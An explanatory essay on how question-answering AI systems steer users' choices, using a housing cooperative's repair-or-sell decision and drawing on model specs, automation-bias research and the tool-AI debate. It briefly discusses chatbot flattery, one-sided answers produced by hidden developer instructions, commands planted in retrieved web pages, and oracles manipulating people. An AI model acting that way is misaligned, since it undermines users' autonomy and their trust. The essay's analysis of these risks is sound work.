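# How trusted question-answering AI systems shape users' beliefs and the direction of groups

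## What it means to steer people by answering their questions

A question-answering system (an adviser, for short) is a computer system that replies to requests and takes no other action. Examples include a search engine's answer box and a chatbot such as OpenAI's ChatGPT when people use it only for facts or advice. Writers on AI safety were interested in such systems well before chatbots became common. In *Thinking inside the box*, Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom (2012) analysed what they called an Oracle AI, an advanced AI that affects the world only by answering questions, and concluded that even this narrow design "presents considerable challenges".

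A system that acts can send an email, delete a file or spend money before anyone has looked. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* record that in September 2025 the company added rules for agents, the versions of its models that take actions. Agents should stay within a scope the user has agreed to and prefer reversible steps. An answering system has no effect until a person reads the reply and acts on it, and that person also chooses what to ask and when. The system can still influence what the person does, because people mostly ask when they do not know, and their next step can depend on which of several reasonable answers they get. This influence counts against the view, held by some people, that such a system is a neutral tool because only its users have goals and make choices.

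### How a language model settles on one answer

The households in a housing cooperative own their building together and decide its affairs by vote. Suppose the board of one asks a chatbot whether to repair or sell its old building, and plans to copy the reply into the notice for the members' meeting. The board will see only one of many sensible replies. *What if AI systems weren't chatbots?* (2026) contrasts this with a search engine, which returns a list of pages. A single reply looks like an objective summary, and the reader cannot see which framings and counterarguments were left out.

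Chatbots run on large language models, programs that developers train on vast amounts of text to predict the next token, meaning a word or a piece of one. Given the conversation so far, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. The software picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the step. The probability of a whole reply is therefore a product:

P(reply | question) = P(token 1 | question) × P(token 2 | question, token 1) × …

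A model chooses each token based on the ones before it, so an answer that opens with a building's solid walls is more likely to favour repair in its next sentence than one that opens with a leaking roof. The model initially learns these probabilities from its training text. If investors had written most of the text about ageing buildings, the model would be more likely to produce phrases about returns than phrases about neighbours. The resulting range of answers can be surprisingly small. *What if AI systems weren't chatbots?* cites an experiment in which models of different sizes and families, including GPT, Llama, Qwen and Mixtral, were asked to write a metaphor for time, and all of them produced one of the same two.

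Next, people rate or compare the model's replies, and further training makes it more likely to produce the kind they preferred. People may well prefer a reply that agrees with them, and *Beyond the Monolithic Interface* (2026) connects this training with chatbots' tendency to validate users and reinforce what they already believe. A board that asks "Can we still save our building?" may get a more hopeful reply than one that asks whether the building is worth the money. Developers keep adjusting models after release. In February 2026, OpenAI changed one ChatGPT model to make it more reliably put the most important information first. In March, it updated the successor in response to user feedback, to cut unnecessary caveats and "overly declarative phrasing". These changes required people or a rating process to determine which information is most important and which caveats are unnecessary.

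Written instructions, which the model receives along with the user's question, also shape its answers. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's public rules for its models, ranks OpenAI's own messages above those of a developer (a business that builds an application on the model), and the developer's above the user's. Users may not know that the higher-ranking messages exist. In one worked example, a developer tells the model to answer as an opponent of affirmative action, and a user asks whether it believes in affirmative action. OpenAI marks the one-sided reply as correct, while noting that the user may be unaware of the instruction.

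Written rules do not fully determine how an AI system answers. *SpecEval* (2025) audited 16 models from six developers against published rules, using language models as judges. Anthropic was the most compliant developer, and its Claude 3.7 Sonnet averaged 84% on the company's own rules. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 averaged 79% and did worse on avoiding political manipulation. Newer models have replaced both, so the percentages are dated.

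Many chatbots can also search the web before they reply. The software adds the retrieved text to the conversation, which the model then continues. Under OpenAI's rules, a command hidden in a retrieved page has no authority by default. The page's facts can still enter the reply, so the answer the cooperative gets may depend on whether the search found a tenants' guide or a property firm's blog.

### One building, two accurate answers

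Suppose the following facts about a housing cooperative are all true. An engineer has found the building's structure sound, but the roof and heating are worn out. Repairs would require a shared loan and higher monthly charges, though these would stay below local rents. Two in three comparable renovations kept to their budget, and the members would have to pay for any overrun. A buyer has offered enough to clear the cooperative's debts and give every household a share in cash, but not enough for a similar flat nearby. Some members live on pensions.

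The chatbot might reply:

> The building is structurally sound, and two out of three comparable renovations keep to their budget. Your monthly charges would rise but stay below local rents, and every household would keep its home. The money from a sale would not buy a similar flat in the neighbourhood. Repair is the safer choice. A good first step is to ask contractors for quotes.

Or it might reply:

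> The roof and the heating are worn out, and you would have to borrow to replace them. One in three similar renovations runs over budget, and your members, including those on pensions, would pay the difference. The current offer would clear your debts and give every household its share in cash. Selling is the safer choice. A good first step is to ask a solicitor to review the offer.

Neither reply misstates a fact. Suppose most members have already decided, split about evenly between the two sides, and the few undecided members read only the notice. The cooperative probably keeps its building if the notice includes the first reply and probably sells it if the notice includes the second.

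Much of the difference between the replies comes from which facts they include. The first covers local rents and the price of nearby flats, which the second leaves out in favor of pensions and the liability for overruns. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, revised March 2026) raises the worry that even purely informational influence could manipulate people through the choice of what to present. Its example is nutrition labels, whose accurate figures may lead shoppers to choose by health rather than by taste.

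Both replies give the same statistic about budgets but frame it differently. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, some evidence suggests that patients more readily choose an operation when it is described as having a 90% survival rate than when the same operation is described as having a 10% fatality rate. The word "safer" is also a frame. It refers to the risk of losing a home in the first reply and the risk of losing money in the second, and facts about the building can't determine which risk the members should fear more.

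Both verdicts also sound certain. Listeners normally use a speaker's certainty to help judge how far to change their own minds, but *Technological folie à deux* (2025) points out that this is unreliable with chatbots, whose replies are fluent and confident however accurate they are. "Repair looks better if your members can live with debt" would have left the undecided more to think about, as would an answer with no recommendation. OpenAI treats a plain yes to "Should I break up with him?" as a violation because it decides for the user. Each recommendation to the cooperative also includes a first step, and a board that has spent a month collecting contractors' quotes is already some way towards repairing.

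Omissions in a reply are harder to notice because nothing marks them. Declining to answer also has an effect. OpenAI's rules describe refusal to discuss a polarizing topic as "itself a form of agenda", since silence implicitly endorses the status quo. By that reasoning, an AI that declined to discuss the cooperative's worn-out roof would implicitly endorse leaving it as it is.

Giving both sides is a partial remedy. OpenAI illustrates this approach with two replies to someone who asks whether to adopt a dog or buy one from a breeder. The rejected reply lists ethical, environmental and social reasons for choosing a shelter. The approved one gives merits and drawbacks for each option and then matches the options to different kinds of owner. A reply like the approved one would serve the cooperative better than either of the two above. It would still have to name one option first and decide how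 many drawbacks to give each, so possible replies would still differ, though by less.

### What counts as steering

Steering means moving people's beliefs, goals or choices in one direction, compared with what another equally defensible answer would have done. It needs no intention. Two answers are equally defensible when both fit the evidence and address the question, so that a well-informed reviewer with no stake in the outcome would have no good reason to accept one and reject the other. For replies A and B to the cooperative, the size of the effect on an undecided member is

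P(votes to repair | reads A) − P(votes to repair | reads B).

If the difference is zero, the choice between the replies did not matter. If it is positive, A steers towards repair relative to B, and B steers towards sale relative to A. The definition applies without deciding which reply is neutral, and perhaps neither is.

Counting every change of belief as steering would be too broad. In *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023) discuss a proposal to measure influence from a person's starting point. They find it inadequate because people change without being manipulated, and many changes are good for them, as when a news service keeps its readers informed. Suppose a member believes that the building is about to collapse, and the reply cites the engineer's finding. Her belief changes, but nobody has steered her, because every defensible reply would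 have changed it.

Experiments on conspiracy beliefs, summarized in *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (2025), follow the same pattern. A chatbot answered people's own reasons for a belief with factual counterevidence, and the belief weakened. The effect disappeared when the researchers told the chatbot to persuade without counterevidence. A definition of steering that covered both this kind of correction and the cooperative's two replies would be of little use. OpenAI's wording has narrowed over time. *Introducing the Model Spec*, the 2024 post that presented the first draft of the rules, included the default "Don't try to change anyone's mind". The 2025 edition forbids the model to steer users in pursuit of its own agenda.

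Carroll and colleagues also describe a more careful baseline, an estimate of how people would have changed without the system. This suits a recommender system, which selects videos or news for people who would have watched or read something anyway. It suits an adviser less well, because without the chatbot the board might have asked a lawyer or a cousin who sells houses, whose answers would have leanings of their own. Comparing two defensible replies avoids having to guess what the board would have heard instead.

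A definition of steering that requires intentional manipulation is too narrow. Many philosophers treat intent as part of manipulation, which seems right for judging blame. But Carroll and colleagues show how a system could learn manipulative behaviour that no designer wanted, by imitating human text that contains it or because it earns approval and clicks during training. Intent is also hard to establish in a language model, because the usual tests require knowing its objective and how it represents the world. And steering has consequences even when nobody intends it, as when an accident of the training text leads a cooperative to sell its building.

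The fact that some influence is unavoidable does not excuse deliberate influence. This answers the objection that it may be unfair to complain about an answer's form, since every answer has to take one and a surgeon must mention either survival or death first. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses the example of a crowded subway car, where passengers cannot help bumping into each other, but a man is still not excused for deliberately bumping a rival for a job out of the door. The rival would also have missed his interview if the bump had been accidental. Steering depends only on whether the outcome changed, not on whether anyone is to blame.

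Informing, persuading and manipulating people can all steer them. To inform is to supply true and relevant facts. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) defines persuasion as any influence that aims to change a belief or behaviour. Persuasion is rational when its goals are open and it succeeds only if the evidence survives the listener's scrutiny. The same paper treats manipulation as the part of persuasion that subverts honesty, transparency and autonomy. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) instead treats manipulation and persuasion as overlapping forms of influence, and stresses that manipulation exploits weaknesses in how people judge and often works covertly. Philosophers have not agreed on a definition of manipulation. Nagging, for instance, looks manipulative to many of them even though it hides nothing. Both replies to the cooperative could pass as information,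 and the vote would still depend on which one the board received.

It matters that answers pass as information, because people defend themselves against persuasion when they see it coming. In an experiment in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026), people talked about a policy with a campaign's chatbot. Some saw a disclosure card that revealed the chatbot's persuasive purpose and practices, and others saw the same card without those lines. The added lines reduced persuasion by 6.83 points (95% confidence interval 4.40 to 9.26), and people who had read them argued back more. An AI adviser with no campaign behind it has no such purpose to disclose, so its users get no warning even when an answer favors one side.

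### Slant, deference and reliance

A slant is a tendency, across many answers, to favour one side through selection, framing or wording. If a thousand similar cooperatives asked the same question and nearly all received the reply in favour of selling, the system would have a slant. A single reply can steer people even if the system has no slant. A system that chose between the two replies by coin toss would favour neither side overall, but its reply could still decide this cooperative's vote. A slanted system steers people only if they listen to it, but *Beyond the Monolithic Interface* argues that when they do, small nudges such as selective facts and embedded assumptions can add up to considerable influence.

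How much readers listen depends on two easily confused habits, deference and reliance. Deference is accepting an answer because of who or what gave it, without weighing the reasons. Reliance is acting on an answer, whether or not the person trusts its source. A member who votes to sell because "the AI looked into it" is deferring. Her neighbour distrusts chatbots but has no free evening to read the engineer's report, so he votes based on the notice anyway. He relies on the AI's reply without deferring to it.

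A third member checks that every reason in the notice is true and finds the case for selling convincing. Although she does not defer at all, the reply may have steered her as much as anyone, because she weighed only the reasons it contained. She may not remember where they came from, and at the meeting she would present the case for selling as her own. *A Crowdsourced Study of ChatBot Influence in Value-Driven Decision Making Scenarios* (2025), which tested chatbots that framed policy issues around particular values, raises the concern that users mistake a model's arguments for their own clarified views.

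## Advice from oracles, experts and machines before chatbots, 1966 to 2019

People took advice they could not check long before there were computers. At Delphi, a sanctuary of the god Apollo in central Greece, a priestess called the Pythia answered questions for more than a thousand years. The historian Michael Scott explains in Chalke Festival's *Delphi* that visitors usually asked whether it would be better to do X or Y, and rarely asked what would happen. If the Pythia recommended X and it ended in disaster, nobody could find out whether Y would have been better, so nobody could prove her wrong.

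According to Greek tradition, cities consulted the Pythia, the oracle at Delphi, before founding colonies overseas. In a legend from Herodotus, which Perseids reproduces online, a man named Battus asks about his voice and the Pythia tells him to found a city in Libya. Historians disagree about how much of this tradition to believe. *Ecisti e oracoli* (Moscati Castelnuovo, 2009) sets out the two main positions. Irad Malkin accepts that most surviving prophecies about colonies are later inventions, but maintains that founders did consult Delphi from the start. Robin Osborne argues that the custom became normal only in the fifth century BC, and that colonies then wrote it into stories about their origins. The Greek Ministry of Culture's *The role of the Sanctuary during the Second Colonization* adds that a city may already have decided to send out colonists and consulted the oracle only for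 approval.

Moscati Castelnuovo finds no rule that founders had to consult Delphi. In her view, Delphi helped communities that could not settle a question themselves. In 434/3 BC, the settlers of Thurii, in southern Italy, quarrelled over which city was their mother city and who counted as their founder. They asked Delphi, which named Apollo as founder. The answer looked impartial, but it took away the Athenians' claim to a colony they had organised.

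### Believing an expert without seeing the evidence

Most beliefs about medicine or engineering rest on someone else's word, as did beliefs that came from the Pythia. In *Epistemic Dependence* (1985), John Hardwig argued that relying on experts in this way is rational. He held that a layperson can rationally believe a claim if she has good reasons to think an expert has good reasons for it, even if she doesn't have the expert's reasons or couldn't follow them, and that insisting on working it out herself would often be less rational. Experts depend on each other in the same way. One of Hardwig's examples was a physics paper with 99 authors, none of whom could have produced the whole result alone.

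Alvin Goldman's *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?* (2001) lists evidence a layperson can use to choose which experts to believe, including their past record, credentials and interests, and whether other experts agree. Goldman warned that quicker, smoother answers are a poor guide, because skilled debaters and coached witnesses can sound better informed than they are.

Linda Zagzebski went further than Hardwig in *Epistemic Authority* (2012). On her view, once I have conscientiously judged that someone is more likely than I am to reach the truth on a matter, I should let that person's belief replace my own reasons about it, rather than add it to them as one more piece of evidence. The main argument for this concerns track records. Suppose a member of the housing cooperative answers yes-or-no questions about buildings correctly 70% of the time and an engineer does so 90% of the time, with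 independent errors. The engineer will be right and the member wrong in 0.9 × 0.3 = 27% of cases, and the reverse will happen in 0.7 × 0.1 = 7%. When they disagree, then, the engineer is right about four times in five. If the member overrules him whenever her own reasons feel strong, she will usually make her record worse.

This changes if the member can tell which cases are exceptions. Suppose she watched water come through the ceiling this morning and is 99% reliable on whether the roof leaks. If the engineer says the roof doesn't leak, she is about eleven times as likely to be right as he is. Zagzebski could reply that the engineer is not an authority for her on this point, but the member can only know that by consulting the reasons she was supposed to set aside.

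Jennifer Lackey also objects that someone who has replaced her own reasons with an authority's word can no longer recognise when the authority's claim is outrageous. Lackey would have us treat experts as advisers, whose word is evidence to weigh with the rest. Christoph Jäger objects that a person who takes over a belief without its grounds may end up with a truth she does not understand. Zagzebski's condition is also hard to meet for an adviser that answers questions on every subject, since a good record on tax law is weak evidence that its advice about roofs is reliable.

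People often rely on something without making any such judgment at the time. C. Thi Nguyen's *Trust as an Unquestioning Attitude* (2022) describes trust as relying on something without asking whether it will hold. A climber trusts her rope in this sense, although a rope has no intentions and makes no promises. Nguyen considers this attitude unavoidable because nobody has time to question everything they depend on. But it also keeps people from asking the questions that would expose a mistake. That makes it risky to trust a source of answers this way, since it is harder to inspect beforehand than a rope.

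### How far advice moves an estimate

These philosophers ask how far people should follow advice. Psychologists have measured how far they do, in experiments where a person makes an estimate, hears someone else's and then estimates again. The usual measure is the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final estimate − initial estimate) / (advice − initial estimate)

Suppose a member of the cooperative guesses that repairs will cost each household 40,000, hears an estimate of 60,000 and settles on 50,000. She has moved 10,000 of a possible 20,000, so the weight is 0.5. A weight of 0 would mean she ignored the advice, and 1 would mean she adopted it. The ratio is undefined if the advice matches the first guess, and when the two are close, small changes in the final estimate can change it a lot.

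Nigel Harvey and Ilan Fischer (1997) and Ilan Yaniv and Eli Kleinberger (2000) found that people usually moved only about a fifth to a third of the way. This is generally too little. If the member and her adviser are equally accurate, with independent errors of variance σ² and no shared bias, the variance of her final error at weight w is

[(1 − w)² + w²] σ².

At a weight of 0.5 this is half of what she started with. At 0.3 it is 0.58σ², so she loses some of the benefit. At 1 it is σ² again, so copying an equally good adviser is no better than ignoring him. The best weight is higher for a better adviser, and is 0.8 if his typical error is half of hers. It stays below 1 as long as her own guess contains some independent information, which is another problem for the view that an authority's belief should replace one's own reasons entirely.

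Yaniv and Kleinberger argue that the shortfall arises because people can recall the reasons for their own estimate but not the adviser's. Others attribute it to people's inflated opinion of their own judgment. People give advice more weight when the adviser has more expertise or sounds more confident. Francesca Gino and Don Moore (2007) found that people underweight advice on easy tasks and overweight it on hard ones. This matters for question-answering systems because people often use them for questions they find hard.

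Advice can still steer people who underweight it, but less strongly. Suppose 50 and 60 are equally defensible estimates of the repair bill. With a weight of 0.3 on the advice, the member's final figure will be 3 higher if she hears 60 rather than 50. That may be enough to change her vote if she was close to the most she could afford.

### Machines that converse and machines that monitor

In 1966 Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, published a program called ELIZA that could hold a typed conversation. It searched each sentence for keywords and rearranged the rest into a reply. If a user typed "I am worried about the roof", a rule for "I am" might produce "How long have you been worried about the roof?" ELIZA's best-known script imitated a psychotherapist who mostly reflects patients' words back to them, a role that requires almost no knowledge of the world.

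Weizenbaum reported that some users were hard to convince that ELIZA was not human. In *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976) he recalled that his secretary, who had watched him build the program, asked him to leave the room while she used it. These are anecdotes, and ELIZA supplied no facts for users to believe too readily. But Weizenbaum had already noted in 1966 that people who think a program understands them may also think its judgment is sound.

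Later experiments studied computers that did give instructions. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999), in *Does automation bias decision-making?*, had students do a simulated flight task with or without a computer that monitored the system and recommended actions. As Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) recounts, the researchers told all 80 students that their gauges were completely reliable, and told those with the computer that the computer was not completely reliable. These students still followed about 65% of its false instructions, although the gauges contradicted them. Psychologists call this an error of commission. The students also made errors of omission, which means they missed events because the computer gave no warning. They missed about 41% of the events that the computer failed to announce, while students without it missed only 3% of the same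 events.

Skitka's *Automation*, a report to NASA on an experiment with the same design and error rates, shows that the computer still helped overall. Students who had it handled about 89 of 100 events correctly, compared with about 84 for students without it. They got about 11 more right among the 88 events where the computer was right, and about six fewer among the 12 where it was wrong or silent. Their accuracy had become almost the same as the computer's, and many of their remaining mistakes were ones it had made.

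They also had not overestimated the computer's accuracy. On average, they guessed that 82% of its instructions were correct, when 94% were. Those who felt that the computer had taken over responsibility for watching the instruments made more errors of both kinds. In this report's terms, this looks at least partly like reliance without much deference, since someone busy steering an aircraft may act on a prompt she only half trusts to avoid having to check the gauges.

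Alberdi et al. (2009) caution against calling every missed event complacency, since operators decide under uncertainty. If an alarm catches 94% of faults and rarely goes off by mistake, its silence is good evidence that nothing is wrong. If the chance of a fault in a given period is one in ten, it falls to less than one in a hundred when the alarm stays silent, so a busy operator has reason to look elsewhere. This explains errors of omission better than errors of commission, in which operators followed an instruction that gauges on the same screen contradicted. Even then, checking the gauges took attention from a tracking task that ran throughout.

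In a second experiment, with 144 students, Skitka tried to reduce errors by adding a second crew member, telling people they must verify each instruction, and displaying the word "Verify" beside it. None of these measures reduced either kind of error. Explaining automation bias beforehand reduced the number of false instructions people followed from 3.84 out of six with ordinary training to 2.59, but it had no effect on how many events they missed.

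Professional pilots made similar mistakes. Aviation Today reports that virtually all of them shut down an engine after a false fire alert on simulated flights from Los Angeles to San Francisco. In a questionnaire afterwards, they said that such an alert alone did not justify shutting down an engine. Mosier, Skitka and Heers found that pilots were also likely to "remember" expected cues that had not been present. People's own accounts are therefore weak evidence that they checked a machine's advice.

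People also rely too much on automated recommendations outside the cockpit. *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration* (Romeo and Conti, 2025), a review of 35 studies, describes this over-reliance as a critical challenge in fields such as healthcare, law and public administration.

### When people reject an algorithm and when they prefer it

Other researchers found people too reluctant to use a machine. Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey (2015) asked participants to make forecasts, for instance about how well business students would do, and to choose whether their pay would depend on a statistical model's forecasts or a person's. Participants who had first seen the model make forecasts, including mistaken ones, were less likely to choose it than those who had not, even when they had seen it beat the human forecaster. The researchers called this algorithm aversion.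 Participants lost confidence in the model faster than in a person who made the same kind of errors.

Jennifer Logg, Julia Minson and Don Moore (2019) found that people relied more on advice when they thought it came from an algorithm rather than from other people, a pattern they named algorithm appreciation. The advice itself was identical in both cases. When participants guessed a person's weight from a photograph, they moved their estimates about 45% of the way toward the algorithm's advice and 30% of the way toward other people's. They also relied more on the algorithm when forecasting song popularity and romantic attraction. Experienced national security forecasters, however, discounted the algorithm's advice more than laypeople did, which made them less accurate.

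Algorithm aversion and algorithm appreciation are less contradictory than their names suggest. Dietvorst and colleagues found aversion after people had watched the algorithm make mistakes, whereas Logg and colleagues' participants mostly had no such feedback. The alternatives to the algorithm also differed, and Logg and colleagues found that the preference for algorithms weakened when people had to choose between an algorithm's estimate and their own, because people favour their own judgment over almost anyone else's. Noah Castelo, Maarten Bos and Donald Lehmann (2019) found that people also trust algorithms less on tasks that seem subjective, such as recommending a date, than on tasks that seem objective.

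Control can also reduce aversion to algorithms. In later experiments, Dietvorst and colleagues (2018) found that people were much more willing to use an imperfect algorithm if they could adjust its forecasts, even slightly. A chatbot user can reword a question or ask for another version, and often never learns how the advice compared with the alternative. Both make the user more likely to accept the advice. The housing cooperative that sells its building will not find out what the repairs would have cost, just as a Greek city could not find out how option Y would have turned out.

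### The comparison with language models

*Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026) compared the weight participants gave to advice from two AI sources and a human expert. The analysis dropped rounds where the advice was within five units of the participant's first estimate, to keep small gaps from distorting the weights. The average weights for the three sources differed by at most 0.056, and none of the differences was statistically significant. The experiment had only 69 participants, so it could have missed a modest preference for either AI or human advice.

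People may rate AI advice more highly without following it more. In *When AI Gives Advice* (2025), experts ranked language models' advice on everyday well-being above the top-voted advice on the discussion site Reddit, but the study did not measure what anyone did with the advice. *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Maier, Wong and colleagues, 2026) measured both opinions and decisions. Participants said how they would split a possible £97 lottery prize between themselves and a malaria charity. Some first discussed the decision with ChatGPT-5.5, some with another participant and some with nobody.

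Participants judged the chatbot far more trustworthy than the human advisers, by 0.92 standard deviations, and found its advice more convincing. Yet they donated an average of £25.8 after talking to the chatbot, £28.3 after talking to a person and £30.4 with no advice, and the differences were not statistically significant. The evidence for no effect was only weak to moderate, so a small reduction in giving remains possible. People also don't always prefer AI advice. Maier and colleagues cite work by Babin and Chauhan (2026) in which people preferred human advice and behaved more generously after it.

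The donations may have been similar partly because the advice was similar. When advisers named a sum, the chatbot suggested £36.7 on average and the humans £35.9. The chatbot affirmed what the user was doing in 87% of conversations, compared with 47% for the human advisers, and advice that agrees with a person's first choice gives her little reason to change it, however much she trusts the advice. When Maier and colleagues asked the model directly how to divide the money, it gave the full £97 to charity in all 20 attempts. They conclude that it suggested much less in conversation because it was accommodating the user's perspective.

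## The claim that a system which only answers is a neutral tool, 1980 to 2017

The objection that an answering system is a neutral tool, and so doesn't steer anyone, takes four forms. The first is that a system without goals cannot steer anyone. The second is that users choose the questions and are free to ignore the answers. The third is that a true answer only informs people, which is not the same as steering them. The fourth is that people also hear from friends, newspapers and rival systems, so no single answer has much effect.

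A person can accept one version of this claim and reject the others. For example, an experiment in which accurate answers changed people's votes would be evidence against the accuracy version, but someone could still argue that outside the laboratory those voters would also have read a newspaper.

### Whether tools can have politics

Philosophers debated whether tools in general are neutral long before chatbots were widely used. Winner (1980), in *Do Artifacts Have Politics?*, argued that the neutral view, which he summed up as "people have politics, not things", misses a good deal. His best-known example is about two hundred overpasses on Long Island, some with only nine feet of clearance at the curb. Drawing on Robert Caro's biography of the planner Robert Moses, Winner wrote that Moses had them built low to keep twelve-foot buses off his parkways, which also kept out poor and black New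 Yorkers, who usually travelled by bus. Miller notes in *Is Technology Value-Neutral?* that other scholars have disputed this history.

Even if the story is true, it is about bridges built to serve one man's purpose. Winner's example of the mechanical tomato harvester is more like an adviser that nobody designed to persuade. Researchers at the University of California developed the machine, which cut the cost of a ton of tomatoes by about five to seven dollars. It cost more than $50,000, so only large growers could use it profitably. The number of growers in California fell from about 4,000 in the early 1960s to about 600 in 1973, and by the late 1970s mechanization had eliminated an estimated 32,000 jobs. Two scholars who studied the controversy concluded that the developers did not want to concentrate the industry. Winner also mentions the buses, buildings and sidewalks that many disabled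 people couldn't use, mostly because of long neglect rather than anyone's active intention.

Joseph Pitt defended neutrality in a 2014 paper, "Guns Don't Kill, People Kill", which Miller reconstructs and criticises. Pitt defines a value as an endorsement of a preferred state of affairs that motivates people's actions, and he locates values in people rather than in what they build. He challenges his opponents to find the value in the object. A blueprint of one of Moses's overpasses gives its height and the depth of its roadbed, but nothing on the blueprint shows which number reflects prejudice and which reflects engineering. Pitt also asks whether the values in a university's football stadium, if it contains any, are the president's, the players' or the students'.

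Miller replies that a value can be any basis for ranking some states of affairs above others, whether or not it motivates anyone, and that people can build an object to fit such a ranking. He proposes that an artefact embodies a value if its function is value-laden, it needs certain physical features to perform that function well, and those features have no other reasonable justification. City benches with high bars between the seats, which stop homeless people from lying down, may well meet all three conditions.

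For advisers, much of this dispute can stay unsettled. Suppose a chatbot recommends that the housing cooperative repair its building, only because its training data contained more text about renovations than about sales. Nobody gave the chatbot the function of promoting renovation, so it would probably fail Miller's test, and Pitt would say that it contains no values. The members' vote may still depend on its reply, and that is enough for steering, whether or not the chatbot contains values. Pitt's argument is a good reply to someone who blames the chatbot, but not to someone who says only that a different reply would have changed the vote.

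Peter-Paul Verbeek's mediation theory applies more closely to advice, because it concerns how tools change what people perceive and which choices they see. In a passage that Miller quotes, Verbeek writes that a gun "helps to define situations and agents by offering specific possibilities for action". A quarrel is different when one person is holding a gun, even if nobody fires it. *On Guns and other Devices*, an essay on the philosopher Andrew Feenberg's website, describes a similar view, that a society where guns circulate freely is different from one that strictly controls them. An adviser might change a situation too. A board that types "Should we repair or sell?" and gets a clear answer may consider only those two options, when neighbours talking on the stairs might have thought of renting out the ground floor.

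Mediation theory relies on descriptions of experience, and people's experiences differ. Miller carried an M-16 rifle for about three years in a non-combat military role, and it felt to him like a heavy broomstick. Geoffrey Canada, who carried a gun as a teenager in the South Bronx, wrote that it gave him a sense of power and that he knew he would sooner or later pull the trigger. Miller asks how anyone could tell which experience is more valid, though he does not reject the theory. This is less of a problem for studying advisers, because researchers can give similar people different answers and count what they choose.

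The technologies in Winner's examples affect people whatever they believe. A twelve-foot bus cannot pass under a nine-foot bridge, and a small grower who couldn't afford a harvester had to compete with farms that could. A chatbot's reply works only through what people come to believe, and this difference favours the neutral view. The later debate about AI therefore focused instead on whether the system has goals and whether the user can refuse its advice.

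### Tool AI and the no-goals version

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, gave a clear statement of the no-goals version in May 2012. He was criticising the Singularity Institute, a research organisation concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, for neglecting the difference between tools and agents. *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 2* reproduces this part of his critique. His main example was Google Maps, which scores possible routes by factors such as distance and traffic and displays the best one. It has no reason to trick the driver, because it gains nothing if the driver obeys. Karnofsky described the instructions of a tool as two steps:

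1. Calculate which action A would maximize a parameter P, given the data D.
2. Summarize the calculation for the user, including what A would probably lead to and which other actions would score well.

An agent takes the same first step and then carries out A. On this account, saying that a tool "wants" something is a category error, and there is no reason to expect its summary to be deceptive. Karnofsky thought that even a very capable general AI could work as a tool, and that it would be far safer than an agent.

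He also distinguished his proposal from oracle AI. In the discussions he had read, an oracle was either a confined agent or an agent with a carefully designed goal of answering helpfully. *Thinking inside the box* defines an oracle only by what it does, and concludes that it might be safer than an unrestricted AI but would still be potentially dangerous. The paper's main concern was a superintelligent system with flawed goals of its own.

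Karnofsky's argument shows that a tool need not be plotting against its users, but not that it has no influence over where they go, because somebody has to choose P. Braess's paradox, a result about traffic, illustrates this. Suppose 4,000 drivers cross a city every morning through either district A or district B. The route through A starts on a narrow road that takes (number of drivers)/100 minutes and continues on a wide road that always takes 45 minutes. The route through B has the same kinds of road in the opposite order. If the drivers split evenly, each journey takes 20 + 45 = 65 minutes.

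Now the city opens a link from A to B that takes almost no time to cross, so a driver can use both narrow roads and avoid both wide ones. A route planner that finds each driver the fastest route will eventually send everyone that way, and each journey will take 40 + 40 = 80 minutes. Its advice to each driver is correct, since anyone who switched back to an old route alone would need 85. A planner designed to keep journeys short for the whole city could leave the drivers on the two old routes, at 65 minutes each. The choice of planner changes which roads thousands of people take, even though neither planner has desires.

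*Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, an essay by the pseudonymous writer Gwern, makes the same point with Google Maps and the traffic app Waze. People use these apps intending to follow the directions, so the apps change traffic patterns, and critics in Los Angeles and elsewhere regularly blame them for making traffic worse.

Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Singularity Institute replied to Karnofsky in 2012, and one of his arguments applies even if the system has no hidden goals. A real planner cannot examine every possible plan, so it uses shortcuts, typically a search method such as weighted A*. With a weight of 1.1 and a suitable estimate of the remaining distance, weighted A* guarantees a route no more than 10% longer than the best. If the best route takes 50 minutes, the program may return any route of up to 55 minutes, depending on details of the search. A hard question, such as how to run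 a business, will have far more plans that are nearly equally good. Several answers then fit the user's wishes and the facts, and the algorithm determines which one the user sees.

Other arguments from the period do assume that the system has goals. Yudkowsky warned that a program which scored its plans by how happy they made the user would tend to persuade people to take drugs. This could happen if the program chose its replies by predicting their effect on the user. Karnofsky's tool scores the action and then describes it, but neither step scores the description by what the user does next. Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014), as Gwern summarizes it, adds that an oracle might manipulate people into asking easy questions, or change the world to make questions about it easier to answer. Both also require a system that looks ahead to its own future performance.

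Karnofsky quotes an older argument of Yudkowsky's that any powerful answering system must have goals, because it has to find good answers among a vast number of bad ones. Karnofsky called this vague, and the word "goal" is ambiguous. A route planner has a goal in the sense that it ranks routes, but it need not have preferences about traffic, its users or its own future. The assumption that advanced AI would have preferences about the world was common at the time. Drexler (2019) observed in *Reframing Superintelligence* that studies of superintelligence typically treated AI as the mind of a rational agent, an abstraction that began as an idealized model of human decision makers.

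Armstrong (2013), in *Risks and mitigation strategies for oracle AI*, listed both kinds of danger together, writing that humans are vulnerable to an oracle's traps, to social engineering (manipulating people into doing something), or to "simply becoming dependent" on it. Unlike a trap, which someone or something must set, dependence can grow around an oracle that has no aims, just as drivers who use a map program can forget how to read a map. Armstrong still considered oracles strictly safer than AI systems that can act. That view is compatible with passive steering, because a system can be less likely to cause a catastrophe and still influence how people vote or what they study.

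Researchers could test the claim that a system without goals is neutral by assigning answers at random. They would write two defensible replies to the same question, toss a coin to decide which one each participant reads, and compare what the participants choose. If the two groups chose differently, the answers would have steered them even though no goal determined which answer each person read.

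### Whether tools remain tools

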